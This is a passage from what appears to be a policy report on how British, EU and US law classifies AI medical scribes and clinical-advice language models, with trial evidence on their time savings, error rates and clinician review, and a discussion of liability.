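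The product in the agent example has two unusual features. It saves notes to the record without review, and it decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. The MHRA doesn't state whether saving notes without review would be enough to make the product a medical device. Bristows thinks it probably would, since software that files notes with no human involved is hard to describe as assisting with an administrative task. That reading fits the other examples, where a clinician reviews the output of every product outside device law. However, the statutory definition doesn't mention danger, and filing a note without review is more dangerous but no more diagnostic than filing one that has been reviewed.

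### Claims and functions

The Royal College of Physicians objected soon after the guidance appeared that similar technologies could face different rules "depending on how they are marketed, rather than how they function". The MHRA's own examples support this. One product summarises consultations and is not a device. The MHRA describes another as "identical in function", but it is a device because its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes. If the class given above is right, these marketing claims also mean that the maker has to pay an approved body to assess the product.

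The maker's claims matter because a hospital that reads "guides diagnosis" may rely on the software for diagnosis, and a company that wants to make that claim ought to prove it. The law also defines a device by what its maker intends, which leaves the MHRA little choice. In the guidance, the MHRA warns that a looser test would cover too much. Doctors use digitised textbooks to help them diagnose disease, and software may summarise a meeting where specialists discuss a case, but neither product has a medical purpose just because its output is clinically useful.

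The comparison with a meeting works for the doctor who was in the consultation and can remember it, but less well for a specialist who reads the summary six months later and has nothing to compare it with. The Royal College calls scribes "inference machines" because they judge what is important enough to include. It argues that if a summary then informs a diagnosis, the software is in effect providing decision support. Several of the studies described earlier give this some support, since the most common error in them was omission, which is what one would expect when a model misjudges relevance. But a junior doctor who writes up a ward round also selects what to include, as does anyone who fills in a referral form. Selection can make a scribe harmful without showing that its maker intended a medical purpose, so the college's objection is really to the statute.

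techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) puts the industry's case. The trade association argues that most scribes are administrative tools and that treating them as devices was always a cautious, interim position. In its view, a framework that imposes identical requirements on a scribe and on an algorithm for diagnostic imaging is neither proportionate nor coherent. That overstates the problem. Device law has risk classes precisely so that it does not treat all products alike, and NHS England had asked scribe makers only for Class I. techUK is on firmer ground when it points out that hospitals can still demand device status as a condition of purchase.

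Britain loses some oversight when a scribe no longer counts as a Class I device, although Class I status does not require an independent test of accuracy. The maker of any device has to register it with the MHRA, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents, and the regulator can act against a maker that fails to do so. The MHRA does not have these powers over ordinary software. In its guidance, it tells makers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before relying on warnings, but Bristows notes that the developer of a scribe outside device law may have no regulatory duty to manage risk at all. NHS purchasing standards fill part of the gap. The Royal College of Physicians expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. Its clinical lead for digital health, Anne Kinderlerer, warned that under-regulation now could lead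 to a larger correction after a safety failure.

Kinderlerer also argued that the decision could leave the NHS with tools that cannot work together, when the greatest benefit would come from scribes that are integrated with patient records and help doctors order the right tests. In a joint letter, NHS England likewise advises hospitals to buy scribes that connect to the patient record, and expects them to move on to more advanced actions such as ordering medicines and tests. A hospital that follows this advice may buy ordinary software that becomes a medical device after a few updates. The MHRA tells makers to reassess their product's status with every change.

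### The EU's five steps

The EU has no equivalent of the MHRA's guidance on scribes. Makers have to work from a general document, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which the group revised in June 2025. Its members represent the national governments. The guidance, usually called MDCG 2019-11, is not legally binding, but manufacturers and notified bodies follow it closely. It sets out five questions:

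1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, does it control one, or is it on the EU's list of regulated products without a medical purpose? If so, device law covers it by that route.
3. Does it do more to data than store, archive, communicate, search in a simple way or compress without loss?
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
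5. Does its maker intend it for one of the medical purposes in the legal definition of a device?

A scribe is software and is normally not an accessory. The third question, whether it does more than store or communicate data, is harder. Blatti concludes from how the models work that speech recognisers and summarising models both do far more. A speech recogniser converts sound into an image of its frequencies, filters out noise, cuts the result into short windows, turns these into numbers and generates the most likely text. A summarising model also generates new text, one token at a time.

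This argument is convincing for summaries, and there is a simpler reason in the guidance. Lossless compression allows the original to be reconstructed exactly, and nobody can reconstruct a consultation from its summary. The argument is weaker for transcripts. A mobile phone also filters speech, cuts it into short segments and encodes it as numbers, and it is still a means of communication. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists speech-to-text among communication systems, which it says normally fall outside the definition of a device. Whether the words are preserved matters more than how much they are processed. A faithful transcript is communication by that standard, but a generative recogniser sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke.

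The fourth question, whether the software is for the benefit of individual patients, is fairly easy to answer for a scribe. It is meant to exclude software for purposes such as population statistics or generic treatment pathways, and a scribe writes about one patient at a time. Blatti reads "benefit" more strictly, as clinical benefit under the EU MDR, but that definition includes a positive effect on how doctors manage patients, an effect that scribe makers advertise.

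Whether a scribe counts as a medical device therefore depends almost entirely on the fifth question. Blatti argues that diagnosis is a process that begins with the history, when the doctor asks about symptoms and past illnesses, and ends with the doctor's final judgement. Most diagnostic devices contribute before that judgement. An MRI scanner, for example, produces images that a doctor then uses to decide what is wrong. Blatti reasons that if the law covers the scanner because it informs the process, the law should also cover software that records the history or picks out the relevant parts of it. Blatti accepts that each product has to be analysed separately, and calls on the Medical Device Coordination Group to take a position.

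The argument would also apply to software that the group does not consider a device. Electronic patient records inform diagnosis at every stage, yet the group excludes them when they only replace paper files. It also excludes word processing and voice messaging. Under the guidance, software that creates or modifies medical information can be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. In one of the group's examples, a voice recording system has no medical purpose, but the software a company adds to it to detect dementia is a device. This suggests that the software has to look for something medical in patients' speech, not just record it. A summarising scribe looks for medically relevant information, but only to write it down, and the guidance does not settle whether that is enough.

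The group states that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. The error rates in the previous section, even if high, therefore do not affect whether a scribe counts as a device in the EU. If it does count as one, they can affect its class.

Companies can also divide a product into modules. A package might contain an ordinary module that stores notes and a device module that recommends doses. The maker must clearly mark the boundary between them, and it cannot exclude a non-medical function from the device if the medical function needs it to work. For example, if a diagnostic module reads only the scribe's summary, the maker would have to show that the summary is good enough for diagnosis.

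### What national authorities have decided

Sweden's Medical Products Agency has gone furthest, with a market surveillance campaign on AI scribes that began in early 2026. Tandem Health, one of the companies inspected, described the preliminary findings in *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026). Inspectors reviewed the company's technical file and marketing, watched a demonstration and tested the product with simulated consultations. Tandem had sold its scribe as a Class I device, but the agency decided that it belonged in at least Class IIa.

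The agency's main reason was that clinicians base later decisions about the patient's care on the finished note, even if the doctor made every decision about that day's visit before the scribe drafted it. The agency also found that the software organised and interpreted clinical information rather than just transcribing it. Finally, it drew on Tandem's own risk file, in which the company listed delayed diagnosis from misinterpreted information as a possible harm and so conceded that its notes can affect diagnosis.

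Tandem had earlier argued, in September 2025, that a scribe was a device, but only a Class I device so long as its purpose was administrative support (Tandem Health (2025)). That compromise was workable in Britain, where the older rules make Class I the default, but the EU guidance leaves almost no room for it. EU Rule 11 starts at Class IIa for software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions, and the Medical Device Coordination Group considers this description generally applicable to all medical device software. A scribe with a purely administrative purpose isn't a device, and one that does qualify as a device probably supplies information for decisions and belongs in Class IIa or above.

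The agency treated Tandem's mistake as minor because the company was already preparing for the higher class. Tandem obtained its Class IIa certificate on 21 May 2026 and says its scribe is the first in Europe to have one (Tandem Health's *Tandem's AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR Class IIa*). The agency's definitive report was still pending when Tandem published its account, and the company acknowledges that it is not a neutral party. It would gain a considerable advantage if every scribe sold in the EU needed the certificate it already has. The inspection covered both whether the scribe is a device and which class it belongs to, but the finding is better evidence about class, because Tandem already called its product a device. However, Tandem quotes the central conclusion from the report and says the agency gave it permission to publish.

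An EU-wide decision may come from the European committee on borderline products. Bristows mentions longstanding rumours that Norway's authority has referred scribes to it. Until there is such a decision, authorities in other countries are free to disagree with Sweden. The rules could also differ within the United Kingdom. A summarising scribe is ordinary software in a Liverpool hospital, but if the authorities in Northern Ireland read the EU MDR as Sweden does, the same product used in Belfast would need a certificate from a notified body.

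### The American exclusions

The exclusions that Congress made in the 21st Century Cures Act are now in section 520(o)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Paragraph (A) covers software functions intended for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, appointment schedules, admissions, inventory and laboratory workflow. Paragraph (C) covers functions that serve as electronic patient records, to the extent that they transfer, store, display or convert the format of what would otherwise be a paper chart. It has three conditions:

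- Health professionals, or people working under their supervision, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records.
- The records are part of health information technology certified under a federal programme.
- The maker does not intend the function to interpret or analyse patient records for the purpose of diagnosis or treatment.

A scribe fits neither paragraph neatly. If it suggests billing codes, that function falls under (A). But none of Congress's examples under (A) is a clinical document, and a note about a patient's chest pain supports the patient's care at least as much as it supports the clinic's administration. Under (C), a doctor who checks and signs the note satisfies the condition about health professionals. Whether the scribe is part of certified technology may depend on whether it is built into the hospital's record system or is a separate app. Drafting a summary does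 not obviously count as transferring, storing, displaying or converting a chart, because the chart entry did not exist until the software wrote it.

A maker may not need either exclusion, because both matter only for software that would otherwise be a device. The maker can argue that note-writing software never met the basic definition of a device, because nobody intended it to diagnose or treat anyone. Blatti reports that American legal scholars generally place scribes outside device law, and that FDA had not taken a position at the time of writing.

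The exclusion a maker relies on matters because Congress gave FDA a way to reverse some exclusions. If the agency finds that a records function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, it can bring that function back under device law by a formal order, after inviting public comment. It cannot do this for administrative support under paragraph (A). Evidence that scribes harm patients could therefore change the status of a scribe that depends on the records exclusion, but not of one that qualifies as administrative. In the EU, by contrast, a product's danger plays no part in deciding whether it is a device.

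The American exclusions apply to individual functions, so a company can sell one product that includes a note-writing function outside device law and a diagnostic function subject to it. When FDA reviews the diagnostic function, it may consider how the rest of the product affects that function.

### A diagnosis that nobody voiced

Suppose a patient describes burning stomach pain and says that antacids help. The doctor orders a test without naming a cause, but the scribe writes "peptic ulcer disease" in the draft note. Regulators in all three systems would want to know how that diagnosis got there.

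If the maker designed the product only to summarise and the diagnosis was a model error, the product remains outside device law in Great Britain. The MHRA recognises that generative products sometimes make such errors, and states that unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". In the United States, the condition about interpreting records concerns what the maker intends, so an accidental diagnosis would not breach it. In the EU, the error would not make the product a device either, because a malfunction is not a criterion. But if the scribe is already a device, as Tandem's is, the false diagnosis is a device failure. The maker must have considered the risk beforehand, and may have to report the failure if it causes serious harm.

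The answer changes if the maker instructed the model to propose a diagnosis whenever the doctor does not state one. The product then resembles the MHRA's examples of insights and suggested diagnoses, and would be a device in Great Britain, probably in Class IIa. In the EU it would be decision support software, which the Medical Device Coordination Group treats as a device. In the United States it would no longer qualify for the records exclusion, and would be a device unless it met the separate, stricter conditions for decision support. The note could contain the same sentence in both cases, so a regulator could not tell from the note which kind of product had produced it.

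Real products can be harder to classify. Many clinical notes have an "Assessment" heading, under which doctors record what they think is wrong. If a scribe's template includes this heading and the doctor voices no assessment, the model may well make one up, just as some scribes record examinations that never took place. The maker did not ask for a diagnosis, but its template makes one more likely. After a few months of complaints about these diagnoses, or praise from doctors who like them, the maker can hardly call them unexpected.

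Regulators can, to some extent, look beyond a maker's stated purpose. The MHRA tells makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from a product's design and presentation. Bristows suggests that the MHRA might treat a maker's failure to restrict its software to the stated purpose as an implied claim to a medical purpose. FDA can infer intent from a product's design. The EU definition depends mainly on the maker's own documents and statements, but the Swedish inspectors ran simulated consultations through Tandem's scribe as well as reading its paperwork. A maker that wants to stay outside device law would do well to have its scribe leave the heading blank when the doctor has not given an assessment.

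## Safeguards for AI scribes outside device law

When a scribe counts as ordinary software, patients depend mainly on the clinician who reads, corrects and signs the draft. The MHRA assumes this review in all its examples of scribes outside device law. Hospitals also have safety procedures, and harmed patients can sue, but these safeguards tend to depend on the clinician's check too.

*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents from health departments, regulators and health systems, 13 of which dealt directly with scribes. The documents generally treat a scribe's text as provisional until a clinician approves it. Atiku calls this convention a "drafting fiction" because, like a legal fiction, it settles who is responsible; the term does not imply bad faith. Few of the documents specify how long a proper check takes, and they leave open whether the clinician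 should compare the draft with memory, the transcript or the recording. Atiku coded the documents alone. The search ended in May 2026, so the analysis does not cover the MHRA's July guidance.

### How widely clinicians use scribes

AI scribes are already routine in some American health systems. At UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, 556 clinicians had one by January 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a talk by university researchers Afshar and Baumann (2026). The software had drafted 208,447 notes, and clinicians used it for 64.2% of eligible notes. Thousands of facilities nationwide have scribes, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

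Many clinicians who have an AI scribe use it only some of the time. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of more than 1,800 users in which only 32% used the scribe for more than half of their visits.

Figures for Europe are harder to find. England has 27 products in use, but that number gives little idea of how many consultations they record. On the continent, *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that doctors at a single clinic, which writes its notes in Dutch, spent about 30% less time on documentation per outpatient visit in a first evaluation.

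### What the randomised trials found

Two randomised trials of scribes appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to the rival scribe Nabla, or to a control group that wrote notes as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Physicians using Nabla reduced their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those using DAX reduced it by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

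Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, which dilutes the result. Nabla's users turned it on for 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, they spent roughly a third less time on each note Nabla drafted. But physicians chose when to use it and may have chosen the visits where it helped most.

The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller but ran for 24 weeks. All 66 clinicians received a scribe made by Abridge, and the researchers randomised only whether they started in week 1, 7 or 13. This "stepped-wedge" design lets researchers compare clinicians who have the scribe with colleagues still waiting for it, and each clinician with their own earlier weeks. Clinicians spent about 21 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Burnout fell by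 0.44 points on a five-point scale, which Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives as a 20% reduction. Clinicians also worked half an hour less a day outside working hours, but the effect shrank to 11 minutes and lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations.

Clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers about burnout. This is less likely to explain the time savings, which came from computer logs. A larger, non-randomised study by Rotenstein and colleagues had similar results. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five American institutions with colleagues who did not. Adopters saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis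 of 23 studies that also found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, though most of the studies were of low quality.

The trials give much weaker evidence about safety. The UCLA researchers recorded one mild adverse event and asked physicians how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which the researchers describe as "occasionally". These scores leave out any inaccuracies that physicians overlooked. One adverse event in about 15,000 visits with a scribe is reassuring about immediate harm, but a false allergy can remain in a record for years before anyone acts on it.

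In Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes on several five-point scales. The notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Neither average shows how many notes contained fabrications, and the thoroughness score is especially doubtful because automated graders are poor at detecting missing content. Accuracy scores also varied more than those for any other quality, so some notes probably scored well below the average.

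### What clinicians change in the drafts

Taylor and colleagues report that physicians in the University of California, Davis, pilot described earlier changed a median of 9% of the words the AI scribe drafted, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

An unedited note may still have been read. The same physicians found nothing of concern in 68% of the drafts they graded, so many of the 143 notes may have needed no correction. Heavy editing is also an unreliable sign of a bad draft. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot gave all 26 of their graded drafts a perfect score, yet they typically changed about a third of the words in the notes for which the scribe's maker supplied figures. They were presumably rewriting accurate text to suit their own preferences.

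In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and sorted the changes into 713 passages. About 40% of the passages involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses (a passage could fall into several categories). Only 7.2% involved tone or degree of certainty. In one example, a clinician corrected "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. Clinicians also removed symptoms that nothing in the visit supported.

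So clinicians do catch errors that matter. However, many of these edits added detail to a correct statement, such as changing "cramping" to "cramping at night". The sample included only notes that someone had edited, and comparing drafts with final notes cannot reveal an error that appears in both.

Physicians' comments are similarly hard to interpret, because a physician who edits little may have a good scribe or may be missing its mistakes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 comments from 279 physicians. Some said the notes needed little editing, while others described fabricated diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations.

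### How many errors review catches

*For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other health care, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is about an eighth of the original rate, but review could leave a larger proportion of errors in notes written by AI scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying results from older speech-recognition systems to products built on language models. A language model's false statements usually make sense, so they are harder to notice than misheard words, which often turn a sentence into nonsense. For example, the Dutch-language scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, which any cardiologist would notice.

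Research on a system that does more than a scribe suggests that editing does not always improve a note. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, which interviews patients itself and then drafts a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. Primary care physicians reviewed its work in simulated consultations and often edited the notes. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited versions and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or the plans. Many edits only shortened the text, and the drafts may have been good enough already. The physicians also had not conducted the interviews, whereas a doctor using a scribe is present for the conversation.

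None of these studies planted known errors in a scribe's drafts and counted how many the clinicians found. That experiment would measure the safeguard directly and would not be difficult to run. Without it, a hospital can only guess what share of errors its clinicians catch. In the California pilot, 5.3% of graded drafts contained a potentially serious error. If the same rate applied to the 208,447 notes at UW Health, which uses a different product, about 11,000 drafts would have contained such an error. Clinicians would still have signed about 1,100 of those drafts if they caught 90% of them, or about 110 if they caught 99%.

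Automation bias, the tendency to accept a usually reliable machine's output too readily, is a reason to doubt that the catch rate is close to 99%. Atiku cites work by Lyell and Coiera showing that this bias can make clinicians less vigilant when they use decision support. Scribes seem likely to have the same effect, because most of their drafts are harmless. At the Californian rate, a physician would read about 18 drafts without a serious error for each draft with one.

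Memory is also an imperfect check. The Californian physicians graded drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, by which time many had presumably seen other patients. A doctor who no longer remembers whether the patient mentioned an allergy may take the draft as a reminder. Omissions are even harder to catch, since the doctor has to recall something the draft leaves out.

### Time saved and time spent reading

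Hospitals buy scribes largely to save time, and checking the notes takes time. The Wisconsin clinicians saw a median of 50 patients a week and used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes. If they worked five days a week, the scribe drafted about seven notes a day, so a daily saving of 21 minutes comes to about three minutes per note that could go to checking.

A 500-word note takes about two minutes to read. The transcript of a 15-minute consultation might run to 2,000 words and take eight minutes to read, and the recording takes 15 minutes to play at normal speed. The three minutes saved in the trial already allows for some checking by clinicians. A second careful reading would use up most of that saving, and comparing the note with the transcript would take longer than the time saved. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

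Doctors can review a scribe's notes carefully and still save some time, because reading is faster than typing. Tired doctors also make mistakes in the notes they type themselves, and *Beyond Time Saved* points out that physicians with burnout report more medical errors. A scribe that reduces burnout might therefore make care safer even if review misses some of its errors, but the trials did not test this.

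Hospitals can also use the saved time for something other than reading notes. The adopters in the five-institution study saw slightly more patients, which brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician, according to Mass General Brigham. UW Health cut the number of clinicians with virtual scribes, people who write notes remotely, from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million, Afshar and Baumann report. Once a hospital has filled the time with appointments or cut its budget, asking clinicians to read more slowly will be harder.

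Better software could make drafts easier to check. A scribe could link each sentence in the draft to the passage of the transcript that supports it, or highlight drugs, doses, allergies and negations. Links would help catch fabrications, which have no supporting passage, but not mishearings, because the transcript contains the same error.

### Clinical safety standards in the NHS

In England, AI scribes outside device law still have to meet two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use them. Both are information standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as a legal requirement. The law firm Bird & Bird stresses that the standards apply whether or not a product is a medical device, and that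 a hospital is not exempt because it is only running a short pilot.

A hospital that adopts a scribe has to appoint a clinical safety officer, make sure the supplier has completed DCB0129, and produce a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. For the scribe that dropped "null" from "null demyelination", a hospital might record the loss of a negative as a hazard, with the possible harm that a patient is treated for a disease they do not have. The safety officer would estimate how severe and how likely that harm is, list the measures that reduce it, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

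The obvious measure to list is clinician review of every draft. To estimate the remaining risk, the safety officer needs to know how often the scribe drops a negative and how often clinicians fail to notice. A supplier might provide the first number, but the studies have not measured the second. The standards have some value because they require a hospital to think about the problem before it buys, but the hospital can still complete a safety case by guessing how often clinicians miss the error.

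The standards are also older than the technology. NHS bodies first introduced them in 2009 and published the current versions in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. That review is still under way, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026. The documents that Atiku analysed treat monitoring both as a duty of hospitals and as part of device regulation, but they do not consistently specify an error rate that should trigger action. One of them, a testing report from South West England, found errors in the summaries of every scribe tested. The testers also saw accuracy change as suppliers updated their algorithms, so a safety case may describe an earlier version of the product.

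Bird & Bird notes that NHS England makes only preliminary completeness checks on the suppliers in its registry and does not endorse them, so each NHS organisation has to judge the evidence for itself. A large hospital trust may have staff for this, but a family practice has the same duty. SSLMCs, which represents local committees of family doctors, advises practices that a trained clinical safety officer with a professional registration must oversee each deployment. It also relays a June 2025 notice from NHS England, which said that liability for a non-compliant scribe rests with the organisation or the individual clinician who uses it.

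### Hospital governance in the United States

American hospitals largely set their own rules for scribes, and UW Health's are among the most thorough. Its trial team set up approval committees, trained clinicians before giving them access, and published its methods as *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). The team also tracked documentation and usage figures over rolling two-week periods and investigated sudden changes, because Abridge could update the scribe without notice and a new version might behave differently. They detected no drift during the trial.

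Other hospitals document the clinician's review. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that the scribe's notes at Stanford include a section attesting that the patient knew about the recording and that a clinician reviewed the text. This statement helps establish responsibility later, but its wording is the same whether the clinician read the note carefully or glanced at it. Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further in guidance that Atiku describes, and wants scribe software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone reviews it. This would keep raw drafts from reaching other doctors, but it could not stop a clinician from approving a draft unread.

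Accreditation bodies have so far mostly offered advice on AI rather than set requirements. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI on governance, monitoring and reporting safety problems.

A hospital that finds a problem may also be reluctant to switch off the scribe. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten of the trial's clinicians, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital removed the scribe.

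### Who should answer for an error

NHS England holds clinicians responsible for what a scribe collects, and British doctors object to taking that responsibility for software that no regulator has examined. BMJ Group reports that the MHRA's July guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates. They think it endangers patients to let doctors decide whether such software is accurate, because doctors have not been trained to evaluate it.

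American provider groups made a related argument to FDA in October 2026, in response to its discussion paper on generative devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these products, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Later that month, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, proposed a framework that gives physicians, developers and health systems separate responsibilities and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Under such a clause, a hospital may agree to cover the vendor's costs if a patient sues, so the vendor can avoid paying even when its own software is at fault. By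 November, doctors were also seeking protection from liability for AI mistakes, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the developers' side most clearly, though the Chamber also has health systems as members and was not replying directly to the provider groups. The Chamber warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. It supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, and it wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules. Under that approach, a product whose output a doctor must approve would generally need less scrutiny than one that acts alone. This is sensible if the doctor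 catches most errors, but otherwise the maker gets lighter treatment because of a safeguard that works poorly.

Doctors cannot reasonably hand over all responsibility for the notes. Only the people in the room know whether the doctor examined the patient's abdomen, and a doctor who signs a note describing an examination that never happened has missed a simple check. But a doctor who sees one wrong drug name cannot know that the scribe makes the same substitution in hundreds of other clinics. The maker can find that out by testing and fix it. The hospital decides how many patients the doctor sees in a morning, and therefore how much time the doctor has to read each draft. It would be fairer to hold each of them responsible for the part they control than to hold the doctor responsible for everything because they signed the note, and the AMA's framework is closer to this than the provider groups'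 position.

FDA's decisions about generative devices will not settle who is responsible for scribes that only write notes. The Chamber asks the agency to keep software that does not meet the legal definition of a device out of the framework, and FDA has no power to regulate such software as a device. Responsibility for it therefore depends on negligence law and on the contract between the hospital and the vendor. The law is no clearer in Britain, where Bird & Bird calls liability for AI in the NHS "complex and largely uncharted" and advises suppliers and hospitals to divide responsibility in their contracts. A hospital has the most leverage over those terms before it buys the scribe, but that is also when it is least likely to know how often the product is wrong.

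## When clinical advice from a language model needs authorisation

Suppose a doctor asks a language model that can read the hospital's records what dose of apixaban to give Mrs Ellis, an invented patient. Apixaban is a blood thinner that helps prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The drug's labelling halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: they are 80 or older, they weigh 60 kg or less, or their blood creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is 1.5 mg/dL or more. Mrs Ellis is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, so she should take 2.5 mg twice a day. If the model gave her weight as 85 kg, it would recommend 5 mg, which would raise her risk of serious bleeding.

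The maker of this tool sells it to help doctors choose a treatment, so it cannot argue, as the maker of an AI scribe can, that its product only documents care. The tool is therefore a medical device in the EU and Great Britain, where only its class remains to be settled. In the United States it might not be one, because Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device.

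### The four American criteria

The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and FDA explains how it reads the section in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is not a device if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
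2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Criterion 1 restricts the software's inputs. As FDA (2026) interprets it, a single glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. A photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. The dosing tool meets the criterion because Mrs Ellis's creatinine is a single result, but a chatbot doesn't if its maker invites doctors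 to attach heart tracings or pictures of rashes.

Criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals. Software that advises patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. FDA gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. The criterion also excludes software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation is acceptable, as are recommendations on a drug's use that follow its current approved labelling.

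FDA can reverse this exclusion by formal order, as it can with the exclusion for patient records.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA published an earlier interpretation in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and issued a slightly corrected version of the replacement on 29 January.

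Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the old and new versions and find the most important changes under Criterion 3. In 2022, FDA treated software as a device if it gave one answer instead of a list of options. A single specific answer still fails the criterion, but FDA now exercises enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. The agency also deleted a statement that a risk score for a particular disease was a specific output. It will now leave alone a program that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. FDA would still regulate the program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic variants with no established relevance.

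Gonzalez and Newberger are puzzled that FDA did not read the criterion more broadly. Developers get the same result either way, but FDA can withdraw its discretion later. They also wonder whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score without proper validation can mislead a doctor.

The dosing tool seems to benefit from the change. The labelling supports one dose for Mrs Ellis, so a list of alternatives would be worse than a single answer. Diagnosis is harder. FDA will also leave alone software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, but when a doctor describes a patient in free text, the model has to estimate how improbable they are. If it underestimates their probability, it may name one disease when it should have listed several. Its maker can't promise in advance that it will give single answers only where they are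 justified.

The new guidance also reduces the disclosure recommended under Criterion 4. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 recommendations "virtually impossible to meet", partly because developers feared giving away trade secrets. Developers can now summarise their general approach in as much detail as suits the user, and put the information that matters most for the decision first.

### When the explanation may be false

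Criterion 4 matters most for generative products. FDA recommends that the maker state whom the software is for and which inputs it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the software, including the data they used and the results. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient, including anything missing or unexpected. The decision also must not be urgent, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the output. FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to this criterion, and warns that the bias grows when people need to act fast.

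Two of FDA's examples illustrate what reviewing the basis means. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full report of each study and a summary of its strength, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. FDA does not consider it a device. Another program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, and FDA considers it a device.

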